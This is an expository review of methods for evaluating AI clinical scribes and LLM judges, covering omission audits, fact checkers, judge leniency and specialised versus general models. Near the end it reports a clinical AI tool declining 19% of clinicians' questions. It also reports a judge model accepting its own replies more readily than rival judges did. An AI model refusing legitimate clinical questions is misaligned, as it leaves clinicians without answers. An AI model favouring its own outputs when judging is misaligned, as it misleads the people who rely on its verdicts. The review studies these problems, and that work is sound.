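The audits of AI notes disagree most about omissions. Three other audits used different methods from Biro and colleagues. In *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024) had ChatGPT-4 write notes from transcripts of 14 simulated visits. In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) played recordings of the same visits to five digital scribes. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) asked 31 doctors in California to rate 356 AI-drafted notes from their own clinics.

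| Audit | How reviewers looked for errors | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | Doctors in training checked notes of scripts they had read aloud | 83% and 54% of errors |
| Kernberg and colleagues | Raters compared each note with a list of key facts | 86.3% of errors |
| Anderson and colleagues | Raters used the lists from the ChatGPT-4 study | 76.3% of errors |
| Taylor and colleagues | Doctors judged drafts of their own visits | In 18% of notes |
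| Fox and colleagues | Models searched for 11 kinds of fault and anything else, then rejected what they could defend | 23.1% of findings, in 15.4% of notes |

How raters searched for errors explains part of the spread. A list of key facts helps a rater find missing facts but not invented ones, so the two studies that used lists were likely to find mostly omissions. Fox and colleagues searched separately for each type of error, such as wrong doses, invented content and confused dates, which made them more likely to find errors other than omissions.

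Their strict standard then removed most of the omissions they had found. The models upheld 24.6% of the candidates from the search for invented content. If they had upheld candidates from the search for omissions at the same rate, that search would have contributed about 315 findings instead of 78, and omissions would have made up about 44% of the total instead of 23.1%. One reason for the rejections was a rule that a fact is not omitted if it appears anywhere in the note. A model that audited a sample of 40 rejected omissions attributed ten of the rejections to this rule. Under it, a note that put Mr Hale's penicillin allergy under "Social history" would not have omitted the allergy, even though a doctor who looked only at the allergy section would miss it.

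Taylor and colleagues used a more personal standard, asking each doctor whether the draft left out anything "that you would have included" when writing without the software. The doctors typically answered from memory about four hours after the visit, so they could have forgotten the same facts that the scribe left out. Their figure of 18% of notes is close to the 15.4% that Fox and colleagues found, but the two teams' standards were so different that the match is little evidence that either figure is right.

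Products also differ. The two scribes that Biro and colleagues tested were 29 percentage points apart, even though both went through the same review process. When Fox and colleagues applied four standards to the same candidates, the omission share ranged from 22.3% to 33.9%, a gap of about 12 points. The shares in published audits are 32 points apart, so the experiment supports a weaker claim than Fox and colleagues' argument that a difference in instruments alone could produce a spread that wide. The search method, the products and the consultations probably account for much of the rest of the spread.

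The studies by Kernberg and by Anderson are easier to compare because they share visits and lists of facts. ChatGPT-4 made an average of 23.6 errors per note, and the five scribes made 16.4, even though the scribes worked from audio and ChatGPT-4 had a professional transcript. The raters and error categories were not identical, but differences in software are more likely to explain this gap than they would be to explain a gap between two unrelated audits. All of this software has since changed.

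### When a reasonable inference counts as support

Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), who work for the clinical documentation software vendor Augnito, tested a different part of the standard in *Beyond Literal Summarization*. They had a language model check AI notes from 100 consultations. At first the model flagged every claim that the transcript did not state explicitly, and the average hallucination rate was 35.2%. The rate fell to 9.1% when they told the model to accept paraphrases, medical synonyms and reasonable inferences. Human annotators found a rate of 10.4%. Because the model judged each claim separately, these figures are best read as the average share of a note's claims that were hallucinated, not the share of notes with an error.

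The first check was too literal and flagged wording that no clinician would call a hallucination. It flagged "nausea without emesis" because the patient had said "vomiting", and lisinopril because the patient had used the brand name, Zestril.

The second check was sometimes too lenient. One patient had burning stomach pain and took ibuprofen daily. The doctor ordered tests without naming a diagnosis, but the note listed "Peptic ulcer disease" without a "possible" or "likely", and the model accepted it. The model also accepted "Alert, in no acute distress" as a standard summary for a patient with normal vital signs, although the transcript mentions no vital signs. It also accepted a plan to consider a specialist referral that the doctor had not mentioned. Under the rules in the previous section, a reviewer would reject the diagnosis for its false certainty and the other two as inventions.

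The drop from 35.2% to 9.1% also has more than one cause. For the second check, the team gave the model reference material on medical terms and drug names, and told it to look for support in every section of the note's facts, not just the matching one. The study does not separate the effects of these changes from that of accepting inferences. The 9.1% is close to the annotators' 10.4%, but this does not prove that the second check was accurate, since a model and a clinician can flag similar numbers of claims without flagging the same ones.

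### Physicians' notes as a comparison

An evaluator can make an error rate easier to interpret by having the same reviewers judge notes that clinicians wrote. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) did this with 97 recorded visits in five specialties. The lead author worked for Suki, which sells the AI scribe that the study tested. For each visit, the scribe wrote one note, and a specialist who had not met the patient wrote another from the same recording and transcript. Two reviewers from the specialty then rated both notes without knowing who or what had written them. One yes-or-no question was whether any inaccuracies came from hallucinated content.

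The reviewers flagged hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes. The physicians' rate is a baseline, which leaves a difference of 11 percentage points to explain. Some of the hallucinations flagged in the physicians' notes may be real, since physicians also write down things that nobody said, and some may be inferences that the reviewers judged too strictly. A strict reviewer would tend to raise both figures, so the difference between them depends less on the reviewer than either figure does alone.

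The error count still depends to some extent on the reviewing standard. In the study by Fox and colleagues, the three scribes' error counts differed widely under one instruction and were almost equal under the other, and the same could happen when a scribe is compared with a physician. Length can also affect the count, because a longer note has more statements that could be wrong. Palm and colleagues found that the AI notes were more thorough and less succinct.

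The physicians' notes also differed somewhat from the notes that a scribe replaces. One specialist per field wrote all the notes and could replay a recording, while a doctor in a clinic writes from memory between patients. Physicians' error rate in ordinary practice could well be higher than 20%.

Asking reviewers whether a note contains a hallucination may be unreliable. Palm and colleagues reported high agreement between reviewers on this question. But in a later test with 84 pairs of AI notes, described in *One score, nine dimensions, zero signal*, Suki found that its raters could not agree on what counts as a hallucination.

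### What to publish with an error rate

NHS England requires organisations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions, but as Fox and colleagues point out, it sets no standard for producing one. A hospital that hears 6% from one vendor and 24% from another could be looking at equally good products, since Bergman and colleagues got both figures from the same notes. Before anyone can compare two rates, each report has to state:

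- The instruction to reviewers, word for word, including what to do when unsure and how serious an error has to be. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor that advertised a capture rate of 90.2% but counted missing information as a defect only if it was major or critical.
- What counts as support. The report should say whether a defensible inference passes, and whether a fact counts as present if it appears under the wrong heading.
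- How reviewers searched, and for what. Fox and colleagues did not look for stigmatising language or wrong drug codes, so they list both as unmeasured and not as zero.
- The unit, such as notes, sentences or claims, and whether the same error can count twice.
- Who the reviewers were and how they settled disagreements. If models did the reviewing, the report should give the exact versions.
- What the scribe had to work with: live sound or a transcript, a patient record or none, and real or acted consultations. It should also give the date of the test, because vendors update these products without publishing version numbers.
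- How clinicians' notes of the same consultations fared under the same review, or a statement that nobody checked.

If two reports differ in any of these reviewing points, a buyer can have one group of reviewers judge a sample of notes from both products under the same instructions, ideally with notes from the same consultations. The sample has to be fairly large. With 115 notes, Fox and colleagues could only estimate that the error rate was between 20.5% and 36.6%, a range too wide to distinguish two products whose error rates differ by ten percentage points.

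## Using automated checkers alongside clinicians

Comparing two products takes a lot of clinicians' time. In *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours checking statements from 200 hospital summaries against patients' records. An LLM judge, a language model that rates or checks another model's text, is far faster. *Artificial Authority*, a review of such judges in healthcare, describes one that rated record summaries in 22 seconds each, while physicians took about ten minutes. Whether a judge can stand in for a clinician depends on the kind of error and on how people use its verdicts.

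### How a checker works

Suppose a third system drafts this note of Mr Hale's visit:

> Mr Hale has gained 3 kg and has been more breathless for two weeks. His ejection fraction is 35%. We increased his furosemide from 40 mg to 80 mg twice a day. We advised him to weigh himself every morning.

The checker splits the note into single claims and searches the source for passages relevant to each one. A language model then compares the claim with those passages and labels it supported, contradicted or not addressed.

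| Claim | What the transcript contains | Label |
|---|---|---|
| He has gained 3 kg | He reports gaining 3 kg | Supported |
| He has been more breathless for two weeks | He reports more breathlessness on the stairs over the past fortnight | Supported |
| His ejection fraction is 35% | The cardiologist gives 35% from the last scan | Supported |
| His furosemide dose went from 40 mg to 80 mg | The cardiologist doubles the dose from 40 mg to 80 mg | Supported |
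| He is to take furosemide twice a day | The cardiologist says once a day | Contradicted |
| The clinic advised him to weigh himself every morning | Nothing | Not addressed |

Finally, the checker calculates the share of claims that are supported, which is four out of six, or 67%. If it had labelled whole sentences, the score would be 50%, because the third sentence is only half right. Neither score shows that Mr Hale would take twice the intended amount of furosemide each day, so somebody has to read the individual labels. The note also leaves out his penicillin allergy, which the checker misses because it labels only the claims in the note.

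Splitting a summary into separate claims can itself introduce errors. One summary in the study by Chung and colleagues listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, as showing no sign of heart disease, lung disease or an infection around the eye. The model turned this into the claim that the heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eye, which that test cannot detect.

The search for evidence can also fail. A model can read a whole clinic transcript, but a hospital record is usually too long. Chung and colleagues therefore split every note in the record into short facts and retrieved up to 50 of them for each claim. Agreement with clinicians kept rising up to that limit, so some true claims probably looked unsupported because the search had missed the right entry. When the search finds the right entry, the checker can catch subtle errors. One AI summary gave worsening septic shock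 as the reason doctors had put a patient on a breathing tube. The checker rejected the claim because it found nursing notes that gave a procedure as the reason.

### How closely checkers match clinicians

VeriFact, the checker in that study, used records from 100 patients at a Boston hospital. Each patient had two accounts of the same stay, one by the original doctor and one by Meta's language model Llama 3.1. Three clinicians labelled every statement, and their majority vote became the reference answer. VeriFact's "not supported" label covered statements that the record only partly supported as well as those it contradicted.

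VeriFact agreed with the reference answer 93.2% of the time, according to HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026), a news report on the published study. The highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5%. These figures do not show that VeriFact checks facts better than a clinician, because the first compares it with a majority vote and the second compares individual clinicians with each other. Suppose there are two possible labels, each clinician picks the right one 94% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Two clinicians then agree 0.94² + 0.06² = 88.7% of the time. A majority vote of three clinicians is right 99% of the time, so a fourth clinician would agree with the vote about 93% of the time, roughly as often as VeriFact did.

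This comparison may still overstate VeriFact's advantage over clinicians. In the 2025 version of the study, VeriFact's best figure (92.7%) was for whole sentences, while the clinicians' 88.5% was for single claims. On single claims, VeriFact reached 88.8%. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), which describes the accompanying dataset, lists 54 configurations of the checker. Choosing the best of many configurations on the same 100 patients tends to inflate the result.

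Overall agreement also depends heavily on easy cases. VeriFact labelled 27 of the 30 claims in the study's sample summary as supported, so a checker that approved every claim would have matched 90% of those labels. Among claims from AI summaries that at least one clinician had labelled "not supported", pairs of clinicians agreed only 34% of the time, about the rate expected when one of three clinicians dissents. The reference answers are therefore least reliable for the statements most likely to be errors.

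VeriFact did worse on the doctors' own summaries, agreeing with the reference about 79% of the time even when the only options were "supported" and "not supported". The doctors had known things that were missing from the available records. A clinician who adds such facts to an AI draft would create the same problem. VeriFact also relies on the record being correct, so it would mark a statement that repeats a wrong diagnosis from the record as supported.

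*Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could grade the risk of a whole text. Twelve physicians graded 840 AI-written texts from 1 (no risk) to 4 (high risk, needs rewriting). The texts came from six tasks, including radiology impressions, visit summaries and Spanish translations of hospital summaries. The researchers had instructed the model writing the texts to put errors of varying severity into about three-quarters of them, but did not tell the physicians.

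MedVAL trains a checker without physicians' labels. One model writes clean and deliberately corrupted texts, and another estimates how corrupted each one is. The checker then learns from the examples where the estimate matches the intended level. Training raised the average F1 score of five models from 66% to 83% on the task of telling safe texts (grades 1 and 2) from unsafe ones (grades 3 and 4). The F1 score combines the share of unsafe texts that a checker flags with the share of its flags that are correct.

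Nearly four-fifths of that gain came from one small model that had flagged very little before training. OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best of the five at the start, did not improve. After training, it wrongly flagged fewer safe texts (9.4%, down from 13.9%) but also caught fewer unsafe ones (79.2%, down from 83.5%). On 90 texts that several physicians had graded, GPT-4o matched the majority about as well as a single physician did. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o, and a current model may do better.

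These rates would look different in a clinic, because roughly half of the test texts were unsafe. If 5% of a scribe's drafts were unsafe, the untrained GPT-4o would flag about 174 of every 1,000 drafts. Only 42 of those would be unsafe, and it would miss eight other unsafe drafts.

### Why judges miss omissions

VeriFact cannot detect omissions because it only checks claims that appear in the text. In August 2026, the team that audited the three commercial scribes tested whether an LLM judge would find omissions if the instruction also asked whether anything was missing. For *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built 500 pairs of notes, each with one clean note and one containing a single error. They removed a fact from 298 of the flawed notes and added or altered something in the other 202.

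The researchers tested eight simple automated judges. They asked some to check only whether the transcript supported the note, and others to check for missing facts as well. Each judge gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score out of ten, and was asked either once or eight times. A judge's overall score was the share of pairs in which it rated the flawed note below the clean one, with ties counting as half, so guessing would give 0.5. The eight judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission.

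Automated judges miss omissions more often than other errors, probably because they can check a wrong dose in the note against the transcript, while a missing allergy leaves no text to check. Rewording the instruction or asking more often mostly changed how many notes the judges flagged, whether or not the notes had omissions. Letting the judges reason for longer helped some of them, but it widened the gap between how well they caught omissions and other errors.

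To fix this, Fox and colleagues had a model list the facts in the transcript and check the note for each one, instead of asking it whether anything was missing. For Mr Hale, the question becomes "Does the note record that penicillin made his face swell and his throat close?" They tested two versions of this method. The first used separate requests to list the facts, grade their importance and check each one, and it flagged a note if any critical fact was absent. The second put the whole procedure into a single request and let the model reason.

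| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Clean notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best simple judge that gave a score | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Best simple judge that answered yes or no | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| List the facts and check each in separate requests | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List and check in a single request | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The single request cost about five cents a note, a tenth of the price of the separate requests when each consultation had one note. But it returned only a score, so a clinician would have to search the note for the problem, whereas the separate requests identified the missing fact. Both methods missed most omissions. Of those that the researchers had graded critical, the single request caught 59% and the separate requests caught 40%. The methods almost never flagged a fact that was missing from its proper place but appeared elsewhere in the note, though some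 reviewers would not count that as an omission.

Fox and colleagues built the test by listing facts from transcripts, which may favour methods that do the same. A physician co-author reviewed ten notes on which the separate requests and the best simple judge disagreed, without knowing which method had given which verdict, and agreed with the separate requests on all ten. This is some reassurance, but people outside the team still need to test the method.

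The thresholds also did not carry over to notes from commercial scribes. The single request flagged any note that scored below ten, which included 44% of the commercial notes without a verified error. A hospital would have to set its own threshold using notes that its clinicians had already judged complete.

A panel that has already listed the facts each note needs can give that list to the judge model. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, clinicians chose the key facts for hospital summaries, and several language models voted on whether each summary included them. The vote agreed with the majority of seven physicians at a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. Cohen's kappa has the same end points as Gwet's AC1. With this method, clinicians decide which facts matter, and the model has the simpler task of checking whether they are present.

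### Lenient judges

Judges can also accept answers too readily. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, removed the second half of the user's last message from 50 health conversations and had four models reply. A safe reply would point out the gap, ask a question or express uncertainty. The same four models then judged all 200 replies. Two independent clinicians judged 50 of them without knowing which model wrote each reply or what the judges had decided.

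The judges accepted between 66% and 84% of those 50 replies. The stricter clinician accepted 52%, significantly fewer than any of the judges, and the other clinician accepted 70%. Only one judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, was clearly more lenient than both clinicians. Whether judges in general are too lenient thus depends partly on which clinician they are compared with. It also depends on the prompt, since rewording it in the scribe audit made one model far stricter or more lenient.

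Adding judges has limited benefit because they can miss the same errors. All four judges accepted 31 of the replies, but the stricter clinician accepted only 74% of those. Requiring nearly all judges to agree can still reduce false approvals. In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, a study of cancer research summaries, a panel of five models matched the experts best when it accepted a fact only if at least four models did.

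A judge may also favour models from its own company. GPT-5.5 accepted 86% of its own replies, while the other three judges accepted 70% of them on average. GPT-5.5 also accepted other models' replies more often than the other judges did, and adjusting for that reduced the gap from 16 points to about 11. Only 50 of the replies came from GPT-5.5, so the remaining gap could be due to chance. The choice of judge still changed GPT-5.5's safety ranking, from third by the other judges' verdicts to second by its own. An evaluator can avoid this problem by using a judge from a company that made none of the products under test.

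### When higher scores come with worse errors

Developers often use automatic scores to choose between versions of a prompt. In *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, a team at Essen University Hospital in Germany compared two prompts for turning cancer specialists' recommendations into plain-language documents. One prompt contained only instructions, and the other added an expert-written example of each section the model had to write.

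The examples improved the automatic scores of all eight models tested. For the best model, Meta's Llama 3.3, the median ROUGE score for word overlap with an expert's document rose from 0.53 to 0.67, and BERTScore rose from 0.53 to 0.63. Seven oncologists then checked the documents Llama wrote for 25 patients with and without the examples, not knowing which prompt had produced each one. The number with at least one critical error, meaning one that could harm the patient, rose from 5 of 25 without the examples to 10 of 25 with them.

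Most of the increase came from the model copying medical content from the examples as well as their style. It recommended a drug from an example to a patient who had no indication for it, and it cited trials from the examples in place of the patient's own evidence. The rise in critical errors was not statistically significant with only 25 patients, so the study does not prove that the examples made the documents more dangerous. But a developer who relied on the scores would have chosen the second prompt without learning that the model had copied drugs from the examples.

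An LLM judge might not have solved the problem. In earlier work on the same kind of document, the team found that a judge could not reliably tell a safe simplification from a factual error.

### Correcting a judge with clinicians' ratings

A biased judge can still be useful if clinicians measure its bias. The judge rates every text, and clinicians rate a random sample of the same texts. The evaluator then adds the average difference between the two in that sample to the judge's overall average:

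> corrected average = judge's average on all texts + (clinicians' average − judge's average, both on the sample)

Suppose an automated judge finds a serious error in 12% of 1,000 notes. Clinicians review 100 of these at random and find a serious error in 18%, while the judge had flagged 11% of the same 100. The corrected rate is 12 + (18 − 11) = 19%. The judge flagged too few notes, and the correction removes this bias on average, but only if the sample is random. If clinicians review only notes that the judge flagged, they learn nothing about the errors it missed.

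Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, shows how to work out how many clinician reviews this design needs. Let n\* be the number of reviews that would give the desired precision without a judge, N the number of texts that the judge rates, and n the number that clinicians rate. Let ρ² be the share of the variation in clinicians' ratings that the judge's ratings predict, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). If every text has the same chance of a clinician's review, Kim's condition is:

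> 1/n\* = (1/N) × [1 + (N/n − 1) × (1 − ρ²)]

Solving for n gives:

> n = N(1 − ρ²) / (N/n\* − ρ²)

Suppose the evaluators want the precision of 200 clinician reviews, which would estimate an error rate near 20% to within about 5.5 percentage points. If the judge rates 2,000 notes and ρ² is 0.7, they need n = 2,000 × 0.3 / (10 − 0.7), or 65 clinician reviews. Having the judge rate more notes would reduce this number only slightly, because n cannot fall below 200 × (1 − ρ²), which is 60 here. If ρ² is 0.3, the evaluators need 145 clinician reviews, and if it is 0 they need all 200.

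A ρ² of 0.7 is hard to reach because it requires a correlation of about 0.84 between judge and clinicians. Omission checkers have much lower correlations. If half of the notes had an omission, the single-request method of Fox and colleagues would have a ρ² of only about 0.14. Running it on 2,000 notes would reduce the clinicians' work from 200 reviews to 175.

Evaluators have to estimate ρ² from a pilot in which clinicians and the judge rate the same texts. If the estimate is too high, the study will have too few clinician reviews and its result will be less precise than planned. Kim also suggests sending clinicians more of the texts on which the judge is weak. In an example with two groups of 500 texts, where ρ² is 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other, clinicians would review 33 from the first and 61 from the second, for a total of 94, compared with the 101 that an even split would require. The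 method treats clinicians' ratings as the truth, so it cannot correct for errors that clinicians miss.

### Screening, counting and deciding

A judge can screen notes by choosing which ones clinicians check first. A false alarm then takes a clinician a few minutes to check against the source passage. Clinicians should also check a random sample of the notes that the judge passed. In the example where 5% of drafts were unsafe, about one in 100 passed drafts would still be unsafe. A random sample of 100 passed drafts would have more than a one-in-three chance of including no unsafe ones, so finding none is only weak evidence that the rest are safe.

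Evaluators may use a judge model to count errors if clinicians have rated a random sample under the same instruction and the published rate is corrected using those ratings. Each product needs a separate correction, because the judge may miss more errors in one style of writing than in another. Evaluators should also redo the correction when the judge model, its instruction or the scribe changes. This approach works better for wrong doses and invented findings than for omissions, because checking for omissions requires a list of facts that clinicians have approved.

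An automated judge should not be the only basis for deciding whether a draft can enter the record unread, which of two products is safer or how serious an error is. Severity is especially uncertain. The physician who worked with Fox and colleagues regraded ten facts that their software had graded as critical, at first without seeing the software's grades. The physician considered all ten clinically relevant but initially rated only one as critical. After a second look with more context, that number rose to six.

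## Measuring domain specificity

A draft can avoid factual errors by saying very little. In draft A, "will repeat his blood tests soon" is not false, but it does not tell a nurse which test to book or when. Evaluators often say that such a draft lacks domain specificity, a phrase they use for three different things:

- Specialty content and conventions. A heart failure note should give the ejection fraction and the patient's weight, in the order and shorthand that the clinic uses.
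- Precision. "Furosemide 80 mg once a day" is more precise than "a higher dose of his water tablet".
- Specialised training. The developer has trained the model on medical text, or built it to search the medical literature before it answers.

A blinded panel can rate only the content, conventions and precision of a note, not the training of the model that wrote it, because a medically trained model can write a vague note and a general model can write a precise one. The panel should score precision separately. For example, "HFrEF, SOB worse, diuretic increased, bloods to follow" is fluent cardiologist's shorthand but gives no dose or date, while "He now takes 80 mg of his water tablet every morning" is precise, but few cardiologists would write it that way.

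### Scales, checklists and counts

An anchored scale describes in words what each score means, so that different raters use the scores in roughly the same way. Clinicians from the specialty should write the descriptions, because they know what their colleagues need. A scale for Mr Hale's clinic might look like this:

| Score | Content and conventions | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Could describe almost any heart patient | Gives no amounts or dates that a reader could act on |
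| 2 | Is recognisably about heart failure but leaves out most of what the clinic records | Gives a few of them |
| 3 | Has most of what the clinic records, perhaps in unfamiliar wording | Gives most of them |
| 4 | Has everything the clinic records, in its usual order and terms | Gives all that a colleague needs to carry out the plan |

Draft B would score 4 on both. Draft A would score 1 for content and 2 for precision.

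A checklist divides the overall impression into separate items. The clinic might expect every note to include the ejection fraction, the change in weight, the specific signs of fluid, the furosemide dose before and after the visit, and the date of the next kidney test. Draft B includes all five, while draft A includes none in full.

The specialty checklist stays the same for every patient, whereas reviewers looking for omissions draw up a list of needed facts from each transcript. The checklist leaves out the penicillin allergy because every specialty needs to know about it, so draft B gets full marks despite its most dangerous fault. Raters also need a "not available" option when, for example, nobody mentioned the patient's weight. If they mark the weight as missing, a scribe could improve its score by inventing one.

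Evaluators can also count actionable details, which are those a reader could act on without looking anything up, such as a drug, a dose, a named test or a date. Counting is less subjective than rating on a scale, but text with more details scores higher whether or not those details are correct.

### Precise statements can be wrong in more ways

Suppose three systems each write the follow-up line of Mr Hale's note. The cardiologist ordered a kidney blood test to be done in a week and said nothing else about follow-up.

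| Follow-up line | Actionable details | Correct | Contradicted by the transcript | Not in the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We will repeat his blood tests soon." | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Repeat kidney blood test in one week." | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| "Repeat kidney blood test in four weeks at his GP surgery. Call the clinic if potassium is below 3.5." | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Counting details would rank the last line first, and it reads like the work of a careful specialist, but it is the most dangerous of the three. Doubling the furosemide can harm Mr Hale's kidneys, and a test after four weeks may find the damage too late. The vague line might at least prompt the nurse to ask. But counting errors would rank the vague line equal to the correct one, since neither contains a false statement.

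Evaluators can avoid both mistakes by reporting both the share of needed details that the text gives correctly and the share of its stated details that are correct. The needed details here are the test and its date. The vague line gives neither and has no details to check. The second line scores two out of two on both measures. The last line gives one of the two needed details, and only one of its four stated details is correct.

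More precise notes usually contain more errors, even if the writer is equally careful. If each detail has a 95% chance of being right, the formula used earlier for sentences gives a note with two details a 90% chance of being error-free, but a note with 20 details only a 36% chance. Comparisons of error rates per note should therefore also report the number of details per note.

Asking a model to write like a specialist can also make it invent details. In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3.5-27B answered questions about bones, joints and muscles with and without an instruction to act as a specialist in that field. A surgeon in training and a medical student compared the answers without knowing which ones came from the specialist instruction. They preferred the plain answer 41 times and the specialist answer 23 times. In one case, when told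 to act as a specialist and write a progress note from a conversation on a trauma ward, the model recorded a blood pressure of 128/78 and a heart rate of 72, although the conversation included neither measurement.

The same kind of instruction helped with a narrower task, assigning hospital summaries to one of 17 disease categories. Telling ten models to act as the matching specialist raised their accuracy by 3 to 11 percentage points. Because the models only picked a category, they could not invent clinical details such as a blood pressure reading.

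Precision is valuable when the narrower statement is right. Ronaghi, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Adaptation of New-Generation LLMs using Legacy Clinical Models*, describe CAPT, a method that lets an older clinical model influence the wording of a newer general one. At each step, the general model proposes its 20 likeliest next tokens, which are words or parts of words. CAPT then scores each token using the probabilities p that three models give it:

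> score = log p(new general model) + [log p(old clinical model) − log p(old model before clinical training)]

The part in brackets isolates the effect of clinical training, so a token moves up the ranking if that training made it more likely. In a plan for a patient recovering from surgery on a dialysis graft in the forearm, CAPT replaced "agents" with "analgesics" in the instructions for pain relief. It also replaced a check for "cardiac" symptoms with a check of blood flow in the arm, and shortened the monitoring period from 24–72 hours to 24–48. A physician judged the shorter period closer to usual practice. "Analgesics" is simply a better word, but the shorter period would be wrong for a patient who needs a third day of monitoring.

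Two physicians annotated only five of these plans, so the study gives examples of better wording but cannot show how often CAPT improves it. With CAPT, the share of treatment plans that MedVAL, the automated checker described in the previous section, rated as free of risk rose from 63% to 71%, but the share of radiology summaries fell from 65% to 57%. With about 100 texts per task, either change could be due to chance. Ronaghi and colleagues also found that a jury of language models missed the details that mattered to the physicians. One model on the jury marked down the forearm plan because the reference text described the operation rather than a plan.

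### Tests of specialised models

The clearest result in favour of specialised training comes from radiology. Phadke, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions*, had ten clinicians compare three impressions for each of 200 CT reports from a cancer centre in Florida. The original radiologist wrote the first. Rad AI's system, which the company had tuned on two to five years of reports by the same radiologists, wrote the second. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a general model, wrote the third from a detailed prompt with no examples. The clinicians did not know the source of any impression.

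The differences that Phadke and colleagues report imply the following shares of first choices:

| Raters | Radiologist's impression | Rad AI | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four radiologists who wrote the reports | 52.5% | 43.5% | 4% |
| Three other radiologists | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Three oncologists | 30% | 36% | 34% |

Both groups of radiologists rejected GPT-4.1's impressions because they were too long. The impressions averaged 75 words, compared with 41 for the radiologists' and 34 for Rad AI's, and listed about six points instead of three. On a three-point scale for conciseness, radiologists rated GPT-4.1's impressions about 1.3 and the other two versions about 2.8. They rated all three versions about equally correct and GPT-4.1's as slightly more complete.

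The oncologists, who use impressions to treat patients, had no significant preference. They found GPT-4.1's version slightly clearer but no more useful. A short, ranked impression is a convention of radiology, and the study suggests that radiologists care about it more than some of their readers do. An evaluator who asked only radiologists would have concluded that the general model was unsuitable.

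Rad AI paid for the study and supplied the model and computing. Phadke and colleagues state that the funder had no role in scoring the texts, interpreting the data or preparing the manuscript. But they also report that all five people who did the statistical analysis were affiliated with Rad AI, and that one of them wrote the first draft. Blinding prevented the raters from knowingly favouring the company's product, but it does not protect against a design that favours it. Rad AI's system had been trained on thousands of the radiologists' own reports, while GPT-4.1 had been given none.

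Vendor involvement is a bigger problem in *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* (Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues, 2025). Three of its four authors worked for John Snow Labs, which sells medical language models. Doctors compared answers from one of the company's small models with those from OpenAI's GPT-4o on 500 newly written test cases, and could also choose "neutral" or "none".

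The paper's headline result is that doctors preferred the medical model "45% to 92% more often" in relative terms. On clinical summaries, the doctors chose the medical model for clinical relevance in 48% of cases and GPT-4o in 25%, which is 92% more often. On questions about a patient's notes, they chose the medical model for factuality in 35% of cases and GPT-4o in 24%. On open-ended medical questions with no source document, the medical model had no lead in clinical relevance and led by five percentage points in factuality.

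The factuality results are weak evidence because the doctors' ratings hardly agreed. In a subset rated by three doctors, single-rater agreement on factuality ranged from −0.10 to 0.14 depending on the formula, where 1 is complete agreement. The doctors agreed most on conciseness, and Kocaman and colleagues acknowledge training their models to be brief. The doctors also rated every task regardless of their specialty and often answered "neutral" on specialised material. A neurologist can check whether a cancer summary is readable but may not notice that it lacks something an oncologist needs.

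The paper calls these doctors "employees of our organization" in one passage but describes them in others as external contractors with no prior exposure to the models. It also declares no conflicts of interest, although it tests the company's own product.

*General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath et al., 2026), published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, reported the opposite result. Vishwanath and colleagues had six systems answer 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had typed into its internal GPT assistant. Twelve US physicians scored the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. Three physicians scored each answer.

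| System | Type | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General model | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | General model | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | General model | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | Search summary | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | Clinical tool | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | Clinical tool | 3.17 |

All 12 physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools. They agreed much less about individual answers, even though the rating scale was anchored. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.10 to 0.20, where, as with Cohen's kappa, 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The systems did not differ significantly in harmful content or hallucinations. OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, with a mean score of 2.84. Vishwanath and colleagues take this as a sign that its weakness was communication and not knowledge.

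None of the four scales measured domain specificity, and the anchors may have favoured longer answers. To score 4 for safety, an answer had to include unprompted warning signs or contraindications and advice on when to escalate. Refusals may also have affected the ranking. UpToDate declined 19% of the questions, and if each refusal had scored 1 and counted towards the mean, its actual answers would have averaged about 3.7, level with the best general model. Refusals would still be a problem for a clinician who needs an answer, but they are not evidence of poor writing.

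*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that the vendors objected. OpenEvidence alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying it had declined the researchers' request for access to its system for a competing product. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, replied that they had disclosed relevant interests as the journal required.

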